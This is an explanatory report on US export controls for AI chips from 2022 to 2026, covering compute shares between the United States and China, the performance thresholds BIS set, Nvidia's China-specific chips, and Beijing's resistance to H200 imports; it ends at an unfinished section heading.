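# US chip export controls, the absence of domestic GPU restrictions, and American competitiveness in AI

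## What the question asks and who has the computing power

The United States controls where its most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips may go almost entirely through export rules, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces. A company needs a BIS licence to send these chips to China, but it can install them in the United States without a licence and with no legal limit on how many it buys. Domestic installations are limited instead by money, chip supply, electricity and local planning approval.

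In its newest export rule, from November 2026, BIS moved against Chinese firms that rent American chips in other countries. According to *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, an article in the China and technology newsletter ChinaTalk, a supplier now needs a licence to send chips to any data centre abroad that gives Chinese companies access to more than a small cluster, roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The rule doesn't cover a data centre in Virginia that rents to the same Chinese firm, though ChinaTalk expects BIS to clarify this. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries, but exempts buyers headquartered in the United States if the exporter reports the shipments monthly.

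The US government chose to combine strict chip rules abroad with light ones at home. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which Brackett (2026) summarises in *Supply chain* for the Atlantic Council, calls for more domestic AI infrastructure and chip manufacturing and for the removal of regulations. Whether this combination gives the country an advantage in AI depends on what the chips do, what "restriction" and "advantage" mean, and how much computing power each side has.

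### What AI chips do

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and building or running one mostly consists of multiplying and adding them. Compute is the computing power used for this work, measured in operations (a FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers) or in numbers of chips. An ordinary processor handles a few operations at a time, while a graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip first designed for drawing images, performs a great many in parallel. This is why developers train models on GPUs, as Prospect's *Who cares where chips come from?* (2026) explains. Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium do similar work with different designs, so "AI chip" is the wider term.

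Because companies own a mix of old and new chips, analysts convert their holdings into H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100s with the same rated computing power. The research group Epoch AI, whose counts underlie most of the public debate, calculates H100e from each chip's highest rated speed on 8-bit numbers. It warns that a chip's usefulness also depends on the task, so two fleets with the same H100e total can perform quite differently.

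Developers use compute in three ways. Training builds the model. The computer works through an enormous body of text, repeatedly predicting the next piece, measuring the error and adjusting the parameters. Experiments test ideas, often in smaller runs, before developers commit to a full training run. Inference is running the finished model for users, which takes compute for every word the model produces.

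Leading AI companies use their compute for much more than one giant training run. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, split its 2025 compute about evenly between research and development and inference. In 2024 research and development took the larger share, and most of that went to experiments rather than final training runs. The mix of training has also changed. Zilan Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* (December 2026) cites estimates by the analysis firm SemiAnalysis for OpenAI and its rival Anthropic combined. Pre-training, the initial pass over raw text, fell from 67% of their compute in early 2024 to a projected 7% by late 2026, while post-training, the later stage that teaches the model specific skills, rose from about 5% to 55%.

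A developer with more compute can train larger models, test more ideas at once, and find out sooner which ones fail. It can also serve more customers and use the revenue to buy more chips. Epoch AI estimates that computing power equivalent to one million Nvidia H100 chips (one million H100e) would let a lab run dozens of training runs at the same time, each on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025, up from roughly 100,000 two years earlier.

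Compute has diminishing returns, since each step up in capability takes a multiple of the compute the previous step took. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* (December 2026) concludes that a lab that gave up a big share of its compute would therefore lose less ground than one might expect. The ratio between rivals' compute matters more than the difference in their number of chips.

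### Restrictions and advantages

"Domestic restriction" covers rules that burden companies to very different degrees. A reporting duty requires a company to tell the government that it owns a large cluster or is training a model above some size, but doesn't stop it from doing either. The federal government had such a duty under a 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. A licensing rule makes the company wait for permission before it builds the cluster or starts the training run, so the delay depends on how fast officials answer. BIS already licenses exports, and ChinaTalk's account of the November rule describes the agency as remarkably slow, with processing times rising sharply in the last few years. If BIS also ran domestic licensing, companies could face significant delays.

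A cap limits the number of chips or the amount of training compute, and no one can apply for an exception. The 2026 proposals to slow American AI development include limits on labs' compute. A purchase ban restricts the type or origin of chips that can be bought, but not the quantity. As a current example from China, Heffernan's *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two* cites a Reuters report, based on two unnamed sources, that regulators have told new data-centre projects with any state funding to use only domestic AI chips. Those chips are well behind Nvidia's. Some of China's compute shortage may therefore result from Beijing's own policy, and estimates of the effect of American controls have to exclude that part.

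Congress has also considered the reverse of a domestic restriction. The GAIN AI Act would tie export licences to a certification that gives American buyers priority. The bill is one of five that the Internet Governance Project, a research group critical of export controls, listed in 2026.

An advantage in AI can mean having the best model at a given date, running models for the most users or automated agents, or having firms, hospitals and armies put the technology to good use. In *Chinese AI Will Match America's* (April 2025), Lennart Heim, then at the research organisation RAND, separates the best model from the scale of its use by comparing compute to factory equipment. A firm with few production lines can still make a flagship product, but it cannot make many of them or sell them cheaply. Heim expected Chinese models to match American ones that year while the United States kept its lead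 in total computing capacity. The forecast about models was premature, since Chinese models still trailed by about seven months on average in Epoch AI data that ChinaTalk reported in December 2026. The distinction still holds, because a lab can come close to the best model without being able to serve it to a billion people.

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding has made the best-known case for looking at adoption. His 2024 book, *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, argues that a nation's rise depends on how well it spreads a general-purpose technology, meaning one with uses in many sectors, through its whole economy. The spread is slow, and the growth comes from it. Wellisz (2024), in *Tomorrow's Electricity*, a review for the International Monetary Fund, identifies this as the book's central claim. The book disputes the theory that nations rise by being first in a few leading industries.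 In an interview with Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), Ding gave cotton textiles in the early nineteenth century and chemicals in the late nineteenth as that theory's standard examples.

If Ding is right, a lead of some months in the best model may matter little for national power. The Internet Governance Project uses his argument against export controls, but its implications for them are less clear. *China's AI Implementation Gap* (Ding, 2024) finds that China is the country with the adoption problem, based in part on its limited adoption of earlier information technologies. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a blog essay of November 2025, takes nearly the opposite view. It argues that China is most likely to dominate in applications, because of its manufacturing strength and its government's ability to override objections. Chip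 counts cannot settle this factual disagreement, but chips still affect adoption because every use of a model requires computing power for inference.

### Three links to test

The argument that strict export rules and light domestic rules together help the United States depends on three claims, and it is weaker if any of them is false.

**Export controls cut rivals' compute.** This claim is true only if China has less compute than it would have had without the controls, after allowing for smuggling, renting abroad, Beijing's purchasing rules, and any extra effort the controls have prompted in Chinese chipmaking. Having less compute than the United States does not establish this. Critics put most weight on the extra chipmaking effort. The Internet Governance Project argues that the controls strengthen China's commitment to making its own chips and so work against their own aim. Anthropic,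 in a post on AI leadership in 2028, calls the controls "incredibly successful", but it has a commercial interest in the answer because it competes with Chinese labs to sell frontier models, which are models at or near the highest capability available.

Nobody in this debate doubts that compute helps, but people disagree about how much of a lead in compute becomes a lead in models when the follower can copy the leader, rent compute and use it more efficiently. The ChinaTalk article on an American slowdown cites an estimate that the current ratio of American to Chinese compute should put Chinese labs about 13 months behind, but the measured gap is about half that.

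**Light domestic rules let American firms build faster than they otherwise would.** This proposition is the hardest to test because it compares the present with a hypothetical United States that has stricter rules. It also assumes that rules, rather than something else, would have been the obstacle. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) reported in May that chip production had become a binding constraint on the buildout because new manufacturing capacity takes years to add. When factories are selling every chip they can make, the absence of a US cap affects who gets the chips but does not increase the supply.

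Export controls can add to American compute in the same way. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that advises on careers and publishes on AI risk, points out that other customers, mostly American, buy the chips denied to China. Amazon has said it will lack the computing power to meet its cloud customers' demand this year and next. The first and third propositions are therefore connected, because in a shortage foreign and American buyers compete for the same chips.

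### Who has the compute

By the end of 2025, chipmakers worldwide had sold AI chips with the computing power of about 20 million Nvidia H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Chips take time to install, so the computing power in operation was lower, equal to about 16 million H100s if installation takes three months or about 12 million if it takes six. The computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips* page, so any estimate of a share of the total soon goes out of date.

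The most widely cited national shares come from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* page. According to its figures, published on October 27, 2026, 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself. Epoch AI derives these shares from customs records and data on Chinese production. This method works because nearly all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging, the step that joins a chip to its memory and casing, as the Taiwanese reporter 何 explains in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (2026).

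The American share was 60% to 63% a year from 2022 to 2024, then rose to about 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026, according to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investor newsletter that reproduces Epoch AI's data. Export controls could explain this rise, but so could American companies outspending everyone else. The Astral Codex Ten essay notes that China has no equivalent of the American boom in data-centre spending. The quality of China's chips is more telling, because the controls target quality. China received about 18% of the world's chips by number but only about 10% of the computing power, so its chips are weaker on average.

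Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) gives a lower figure for China. At the end of 2025, Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute, or roughly one million H100e. That was less than the amount owned by any one of the five American hyperscalers, the companies that lead in building data centres (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle). Together these five owned over 70% of the world's AI compute, and Google alone owned about a quarter.

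The 10% and 5% figures measure different things. The 10% is based on where chips physically end up, whoever owns them. The 5% is based on Chinese customers' purchases from a handful of chip designers, of which Huawei is the only Chinese one. It leaves out smuggled chips, which Epoch AI's median estimate puts at 660,000 H100e through 2025. Neither figure includes chips that Chinese firms rent abroad, in Malaysia for example, though in ChinaTalk's model rented chips supply about a fifth of China's compute in November 2026. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* tries to include all legal, smuggled, domestically made and rented chips. It estimates a total of about 2.8 million H100e, with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million that fairly reflects the uncertainty. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat the public data on Chinese computing clusters as lower bounds, since they cover only verified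 systems in an opaque sector.

80,000 Hours states that the United States has about 16 times China's compute, but the national shares of 72% and 10% give a ratio of about seven. The higher figure comes from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. According to ChinaTalk, it compares the top American labs with the Chinese labs and includes the compute that Chinese labs rent abroad. The gap between labs can be wider than the gap between countries if American labs hold a larger share of their country's compute than Chinese labs do. Epoch AI's median estimates for the five largest American labs add up to about 6.1 million H100e at the end of 2025, more than a third of all the compute then running in the world.

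The ratios are even higher for new production alone. IFP estimates that the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much compute as China from chips produced in 2026, assuming no chips reach China through exports or smuggling. Much of that range comes from whether Nvidia's Blackwell chips are rated on 4-bit or 8-bit numbers, since they run faster on 4-bit ones. China lags less in existing stock than in new production because its stock includes American chips that Chinese companies bought or smuggled in earlier years.

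The ratio between labs is the relevant one for the contest over the best model, because chips used to rank videos in Shanghai or advertisements in California don't train frontier models. National totals are a better measure for scale of deployment and adoption. By that measure, the American lead is closer to seven to one, or less if the chips China rents count as Chinese.

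## The first chip controls and the processors built to fit under them, 2022 to 2025

In the first three years of the export controls, BIS repeatedly rewrote its chip rules and Nvidia redesigned its products for China to fit them. This makes the period a good test of whether the controls cut China's computing power. The size of any cut depended largely on where BIS set its numerical limits.

### The October 2022 rule

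The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the controls under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which directs it to control goods that could serve threatening military programmes, spread weapons of mass destruction or undermine American foreign policy. The act also let BIS skip the usual public comment period. The limits on chipmaking equipment took effect on October 7, 2022, the day BIS filed the rule, and the limits on chips took effect two weeks later (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2022).

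In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) justified the controls by arguing that China was using advanced computers to plan military operations faster, design nuclear and hypersonic weapons, and run mass surveillance. BIS also argued that China deliberately merges civilian and military research, so an exporter often cannot tell which use a product will serve. It therefore controlled the chips regardless of who the Chinese buyer was.

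A chip needed a licence for China only if it reached both of two limits. Its processing speed, measured as trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers processed, had to be at least 4,800. Its interconnect, the rate at which it exchanges data with other chips, had to be at least 600 gigabytes per second, counting both directions. Interconnect matters because a large training run spreads a model over thousands of chips, which must constantly swap partial results. Nvidia's A100, its leading AI chip before the H100, scored 4,992 on speed and 600 on interconnect, so BIS had set both limits just low enough to cover it.

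BIS reviewed most applications under a presumption of denial, meaning it would refuse them unless there was a strong reason not to. Because TSMC, a Taiwanese company, manufactures Nvidia's processors, BIS also used a "foreign direct product" rule, which extends American jurisdiction to foreign goods made with certain American technology, software or equipment. A separate provision required licences for parts, even ordinary ones, going into any Chinese supercomputer above a set size.

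If BIS had limited only chips, China could still have bought the machines to make its own. BIS therefore also controlled advanced chipmaking equipment and required a licence for any American item that the seller knew was going to a Chinese factory making advanced chips. For logic chips, the kind that do calculations, "advanced" meant the 16/14-nanometre manufacturing generation or newer. American citizens and residents needed a licence to help such factories, even with equipment that contained nothing American.

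### Total processing performance and the H800

BIS later renamed its speed measure total processing performance (TPP) and defined it more exactly:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak speed, in trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second. The factor of 2 counts the multiplication and the addition as separate operations, as chipmakers do. Most AI chips run about twice as fast when the numbers are half as long, and multiplying by the bit length cancels this out.

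The H100 can perform about 989 trillion multiply-and-add steps per second on 8-bit numbers. Its TPP is therefore 2 × 989 × 8, or about 15,800, more than three times the 2022 limit. The TPP is the same for 16-bit numbers, because the chip performs half as many steps per second on numbers twice as long. Nvidia advertises a speed twice as high, which assumes that the chip can skip many zeros in the data, but BIS doesn't count that speedup.

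A chip needed a licence only if it exceeded both 2022 limits, so Nvidia could avoid the requirement by keeping a chip within one of them. In November 2022 it began offering the A800, an A100 with its direct chip-to-chip links slowed from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second. The H800 followed in 2023, with those links cut from the H100's 900 to 400. The H800's TPP was still about 15,800, but its chip-to-chip links and its ordinary connection to the rest of the computer, at about 128 gigabytes per second, totalled about 528, below the limit of 600.

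An H800 therefore calculated as fast as an H100, and its slower links mattered mainly when many chips worked on one model. Engineers could recover part of the loss by having the chips exchange less data, as the Chinese lab DeepSeek did. For about a year the rule made training in China less convenient but did little to limit how much computing power Chinese companies could buy. In August 2023 the Financial Times reported that China's largest internet companies had rushed to order about $5 billion of Nvidia chips, most for delivery in 2024.

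### The October 2023 rule and the H20

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) acknowledged that some chips outside its limits could train AI models nearly as well as the chips it had restricted. It dropped the interconnect limit, so the A800 and H800 became subject to controls based on their total processing performance (TPP) alone.

A limit on TPP alone would have left another loophole, because a company could split an H100 design into four equal chips, each with a TPP of about 3,960, and sell them all without a licence. BIS therefore added a second measure, performance density, which is a chip's TPP divided by the area of its advanced logic silicon in square millimetres. Splitting a design does not change its density, which is about 19 for the H100. BIS set its main density limit at 5.92, again just below the A100's density of about 6.0.

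For data-centre chips the new rule had two levels of control:

| Requirement for China | Chips covered |
|---|---|
| Licence, with presumption of denial | TPP of 4,800 or more; or TPP of 1,600 or more with density of 5.92 or more |
| Advance notice to BIS, which has 25 days to object | TPP from 2,400 to below 4,800 with density from 1.6 to below 5.92; or TPP of 1,600 or more with density from 3.2 to below 5.92 |

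BIS exempted consumer chips with a TPP below 4,800, and Nvidia soon began selling Chinese customers the RTX 4090 D, a slightly slowed gaming card with a TPP of about 4,700. To stop chips reaching China indirectly, BIS also extended the licence requirement to several dozen other countries, for which it would usually approve applications, and to Chinese-owned companies abroad.

Nvidia's next data-centre chip for China, the H20, avoided even the requirement to give notice. It performs about 296 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of 2,368, just under the 2,400 threshold. Its die, the piece of silicon that holds the circuits, covers about 814 square millimetres, so its density is about 2.9, under the 3.2 threshold. Nvidia stayed under both thresholds by making the die as large as the H100's and leaving most of its calculating ability unused.

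The density limit made chips close to the performance limit expensive to produce. A chip with a TPP of 2,368 keeps its performance density below 3.2 only if its logic silicon covers more than 740 square millimetres, and the largest die that standard equipment can print is about 858 square millimetres. Any company selling close to the limit therefore had to use a nearly full-sized die for a chip with about 15% of an H100's processing speed.

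| Nvidia chip | TPP | Performance density | Chip-to-chip links (GB per second) | Memory speed (GB per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | about 2,000 |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 19 | 900 | 3,350 |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 19 | 400 | 3,350 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | 4,000 |

Neither of BIS's new measures counted memory, and the H20 had faster memory than the H100. Memory speed matters for inference (running a finished model) because the chip must read nearly the whole model from memory to produce each new word or part of a word. For a model that takes up 70 gigabytes, an H20 can do this at most 57 times a second and an H100 about 48 times. The H100 is faster at processing long inputs or serving many users in one batch, which takes more calculation. So the 2023 rule sharply reduced what Chinese buyers could get for training but left them a competitive chip for inference.

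### The December 2024 rule on memory

The fast memory in these chips is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) controlled HBM for the first time. It required a licence for any stack that can move more than 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre of its area. An HBM3 stack, the type in the H100, reaches nearly 7, and BIS noted that every HBM stack then in production exceeded the limit. BIS used a density measure for the same reason as in 2023, to stop buyers from replacing a few large stacks with many small ones.

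The control on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) covered memory sold separately but not memory already packaged with a processor, so Nvidia could keep selling the H20. BIS said that China's own AI chips depended on imported HBM and that it wanted to slow China's efforts to make them. It applied a presumption of denial to license applications for sales to Chinese-owned buyers and a presumption of approval for sales to most foreign-owned factories in China.

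The same rule extended American jurisdiction over chipmaking machines built abroad. BIS presumed that any integrated circuit had passed through at least one American-designed tool, so foreign equipment containing a single chip could fall under American law if it was bound for a listed Chinese factory. BIS exempted many exports from certain allied countries, which could impose their own controls.

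### The AI Diffusion Rule

On January 13, 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS announced the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* (2025) describes it as creating a worldwide licence requirement for advanced chips. Until then, a buyer in India or Switzerland had generally needed no licence.

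The rule divided countries into three groups. Buyers in 18 close allies, including Japan, Britain and Taiwan, kept nearly unlimited access. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes remained barred. The rest, including India, Israel, Poland and Switzerland, could buy chips up to a national ceiling of 790 million TPP in total through 2027, equivalent to about 50,000 H100s. Small orders, up to the equivalent of about 1,700 H100s per company a year, did not count towards the ceiling, and data-centre operators could get larger allowances by meeting security standards.

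Mayer Brown (2025) also lists new controls on closed model weights, which are model parameters that developers don't publish. BIS reasoned that restricting chips achieves little if a rival can obtain the models trained on them. The controls covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP and exempted open-weight models, since anyone can download those.

An American cloud company that wanted the broadest permission to build abroad had to keep at least half of its AI computing power in the United States and no more than 7% in any one country in the middle group. The US government was using this export rule to steer construction towards the United States.

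The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advanced Compute Resources* (2025) gave exporters 120 days to comply. Nvidia attacked the rule at once, and Microsoft argued that it would push friendly countries in the middle group towards Chinese suppliers. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access to Frontier AI* (2025) advised companies to prepare anyway, because it expected the Trump administration to share the policy's motives. But just before the compliance date of May 15, 2025, BIS told its enforcement officers not to apply the rule and promised a replacement, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) records. Formal repeal took longer, but the country ceilings never restricted a shipment, so there is no evidence of how they would have affected American sales or foreign AI.

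### The H20 ban and its reversal

In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the H20 to China. The requirement covered any chip that matched the H20's memory speed, its interconnect speed or a combination of the two, which the 2023 rule had not restricted. Nvidia could not easily sell its H20 stock elsewhere, since other customers could buy better chips. It took a charge of $4.5 billion that quarter and estimated that it would lose $8 billion of sales in the next.

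The administration reversed itself in July and agreed to allow H20 sales to China. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick argued that selling China a weaker American chip would keep its developers dependent on American technology. In August Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15% of its revenue from these sales. By then Chinese officials had summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20 and were discouraging companies from buying it. Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth in the quarter that ended in October. Washington later approved sales of the much stronger H200.

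The 2025 figures are hard to use as evidence about the American controls because Washington blocked H20 sales from April to July, and Beijing did most of the blocking from August on.

### What the controls cost American firms

Critics argue that the controls deprive American companies of revenue for research and give Chinese customers a reason to switch to Chinese suppliers. Businesses raised both points from the start. One comment on the 2022 rule, which a member of Congress passed on to BIS, warned that foreign products, including Chinese ones, would fill the gap. BIS replied that it shared the concern about controls that put American companies at a disadvantage.

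Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the controls a failure in May 2025 and said that the company's share of the Chinese AI chip market had fallen from 95% to 50% in four years. He has an interest in selling there, but the share did fall. The cause is less clear, because Nvidia was offering Chinese customers weaker chips, those customers feared further bans, and Beijing was pressing them to buy Chinese chips. BIS wrote in 2024 that China's leaders had sought an independent chip industry for decades, but it also described new research funding and factories as a response to the controls. The controls probably gave Chinese companies a stronger commercial reason to pursue a goal their government already had.

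Nvidia's revenue up to the start of 2025 doesn't show the damage that critics predicted. In the financial year that ended in January 2023, Nvidia billed customers in China, including Hong Kong, about $5.8 billion, or 21% of its revenue. Two years later, with the controls still in place, it billed them $17.1 billion, but their share of revenue had fallen to 13% because sales elsewhere had grown much faster. Nvidia's annual spending on research and development rose from $7.3 billion to $12.9 billion over the same period. Without the controls, it might have earned more in China, but only to the extent that it could have made more chips or charged higher prices.

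The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, made the strongest case that export controls could harm research in *Decoupling Risks* (2025). It estimated that if American chipmakers lost the whole Chinese market, they would lose about $77 billion of sales in the first year and cut research spending by about a quarter. But its scenario covers every kind of chip, including those in cars and phones, while the rules of 2022 to 2024 left most of that trade alone. The estimate also assumes that research spending falls with sales, which did not happen at Nvidia because demand elsewhere was so high. The estimate would be more relevant in a slump, when chipmakers would have spare capacity and no other buyers.

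*Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling*, a 2024 staff report of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York by Crosignani, Han, Macchiavelli and colleagues, measures the effects of actual export controls on American suppliers. It uses supply-chain data to compare companies whose Chinese customers had come under controls with similar companies, before and after the restrictions. The affected suppliers' share prices fell by about 2.5% relative to what overall market movements would predict, a total loss of some $130 billion, and their profits, bank borrowing and employment also fell. They cut ties even with Chinese customers that the controls didn't cover, and the study found no sign that they replaced their lost customers with new ones in the United States or friendly countries. Most of these cases predate the AI boom and concern restrictions on named companies in many industries. The results are good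 evidence that controls can hurt ordinary suppliers, but weaker evidence about a company such as Nvidia that could sell all the advanced chips it could get.

Washington had faced the same trade-off in the Cold War. From 1949 the United States and its allies restricted technology exports to the Soviet bloc through a committee known as CoCom. A National Academies panel estimated in *Balancing the National Interest* (1987) that American controls had cost the economy about $9.3 billion and 188,000 jobs in 1985 alone. The Soviet Union responded by copying Western technology, most famously IBM's System/360 computers, but stayed well behind. Supporters of today's controls can point to that lag, though other weaknesses in the Soviet economy would have caused much of it anyway. China is a harder target because it has a large commercial electronics industry and trades far more with the countries that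 make advanced chips. CoCom's members also agreed on common lists of restricted goods, whereas BIS itself described the October 2022 chip limits as unilateral.

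## Nvidia's H200: approved by Washington, resisted by Beijing

On December 8, 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China and that the US government would take 25% of the sales. The H200 has the same processor as the H100 with faster memory, and its TPP is more than six times that of the H20. Trump kept the newer Blackwell generation off limits.

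The US government collects its 25% as an import duty. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, and Nvidia ships them to the United States for inspection, pays the duty and re-exports them to China, as described in Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which may explain why the government charges the duty on imports. Some commentators still regard the charge as an illegal licence fee, according to Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026).

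### The January 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the new policy into effect on January 15. It replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes per second. BIS again set its limits around particular products. AMD's MI325X, which competes with the H200, has a TPP of about 20,900 and a memory speed of 6,000, so it just qualifies, while Blackwell chips do not. The looser review applies only to chips exported from the United States to users in China or Macau, so a Chinese company that wants H200s for a data centre in another country still faces a presumption of denial.

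Most of the conditions concern security. The buyer can't be a military user, must screen its own customers, and must disclose any Chinese companies that will use the chips remotely. An independent American laboratory has to test a sample from each shipment.

BIS also added conditions to protect American buyers. An exporter must certify that sales to China won't delay any existing or new American order for any of its advanced chips, "taking into account normal lead times". Nvidia could therefore in principle lose an H200 sale because an American customer was waiting too long for Blackwell chips. But the allowance for normal lead times weakens the protection in a shortage, when long waits become normal. The exporter must also certify that it won't divert foundry capacity (the production lines of contract chipmakers such as TSMC) from similar or better chips for American users.

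The firmest protection caps the total TPP of a product shipped to China and Macau at 50% of the total TPP of the same product shipped to customers in the United States since it went on sale there. An older chip that sold well in the United States therefore starts with a large allowance, which stops growing once American buyers move to its successor.

### Requested, approved and delivered

Between December 2025 and May 2026, companies asked BIS for permission to send 3.4 million AI chips to China. BIS approved 879,868, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China*. Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published the licence records on November 19, 2026.

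The cap would probably have ruled out much of the request anyway. To send 3.4 million of these chips to China, Nvidia and AMD would have had to ship 6.8 million of them to American customers. Based on production figures from its chief executive, Jensen Huang, Nvidia made only about 6 to 7.5 million AI chips of all kinds for the whole world in 2024 and 2025 combined.

According to The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China*, the approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. The Pentagon lists all four as companies with alleged military backing, and together they account for about 31% of the approved chips. Outlook India reported that Chris McGuire, a former US official, called that share "astonishing" and questioned whether the Commerce Department had done any serious security review. The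 department replied that its licensing follows the January rule. That rule excludes military users, so BIS evidently doesn't consider a company a military user just because it is on the Pentagon's list.

The approved chips had at least as much rated computing power as 880,000 H100s. Epoch AI estimated that Chinese companies owned the equivalent of roughly one million H100s at the end of 2025, so the licences could have nearly doubled their computing power.

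Few of the chips reached China. Nvidia had planned to ship 40,000 to 80,000 H200s by mid-February, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025). On April 22 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed that Nvidia had not sold any, because Beijing hadn't let companies buy them. In July a Commerce official told Mast's committee that shipments had begun but were very small. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, and Tencent then took delivery of about 10,000 each in the summer, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*.

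Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips from the H200's generation to China in the quarter that ended on October 25. ServerNews' *Потребность китайских компаний в H200 в несколько раз выше запасов NVIDIA* reported in December 2025 that an H200 sold for about $27,000. At that price, Nvidia's sales come to about 90,000 chips, or a tenth of the number BIS had approved for Nvidia and AMD together. Some of them may still be in Hong Kong.

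On November 17, Nvidia revealed that it had stopped shipping licensed chips to China. Colette Kress, interim chief executive during Huang's 11-day absence, gave no reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology said in an interview that Nvidia had little to lose by then because China had largely refused to accept the chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026).

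### China's restrictions on buying Nvidia chips

Before Trump's H200 announcement, Beijing had already pressed companies not to buy the H20 and had reportedly banned foreign AI chips from new state-funded data centres. Within days of the announcement, officials called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent and asked how many H200s they wanted and for what. One proposal would have made companies buy Chinese chips in a set ratio to H200s.

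Kumar and Sahu's *From Chips to LLMs* reports that in January 2026 the Chinese government ordered customs agents to block H200 imports and told companies not to buy the chips unless necessary. The National Development and Reform Commission, China's planning agency, decided requests for exceptions case by case. In July officials told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could get permission to buy limited numbers for training. Total approvals might stay below 200,000 chips, and Beijing wanted companies to run their finished models on Chinese chips wherever possible.

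Regulators also steered buyers towards keeping most of their licensed chips in Hong Kong, which doesn't have enough electricity to run them. About 600,000 H200s were in storage there by November, according to two people familiar with the matter quoted in a Reuters report carried by CNA, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. If Beijing had let them in, China's computing power would be about a fifth larger, based on ChinaTalk's estimate that the country has about 2.8 million H100e. ChinaTalk's range of estimates puts the increase between an eighth and a third.

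Chinese companies wanted the chips. By the end of October, sellers on the unofficial market were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, three times the price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million of a much weaker Nvidia graphics card that American rules allow, with a total list price of over $35 billion. DeepSeek has repeatedly said that access to computing power is its biggest constraint, and its researchers found that Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 910C, performs about 60% as well as an H100.

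Beijing accepts these drawbacks because it wants China to make its own chips. Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers need customers, and a company that can buy H200s has little reason to choose a less capable chip with less mature software. This is why officials are more willing to allow H200s for training, where Chinese chips are weakest, than for inference.

Unpredictable American policy has given Beijing another reason to resist the H200. Washington reversed itself on the H20 within months and then approved a far stronger chip. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) describes the combination of looser rules from the White House and pressure for tighter ones from Congress as "the worst of both worlds". A Chinese company that built its data centres around American chips could lose its supply again within months.

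In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) soon after Trump's announcement, McGuire instead describes Beijing's refusal of the H20 as almost certainly a bargaining tactic to get better chips. Trump's approval of the H200 fits that reading. But Beijing then blocked the H200 too and kept large-scale imports out for the next eleven months, which mostly doesn't fit, although it could still be holding out for Blackwell.

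China's policy is the clearest case of a rival government restricting AI chips at home, but it bans chips by origin, while proposals for American companies would cap purchases. Beijing expects the ban to strengthen its domestic industry. The United States already has the leading chip designers, so a cap on American purchases would not bring a similar benefit.

### Do exports take chips from American buyers?

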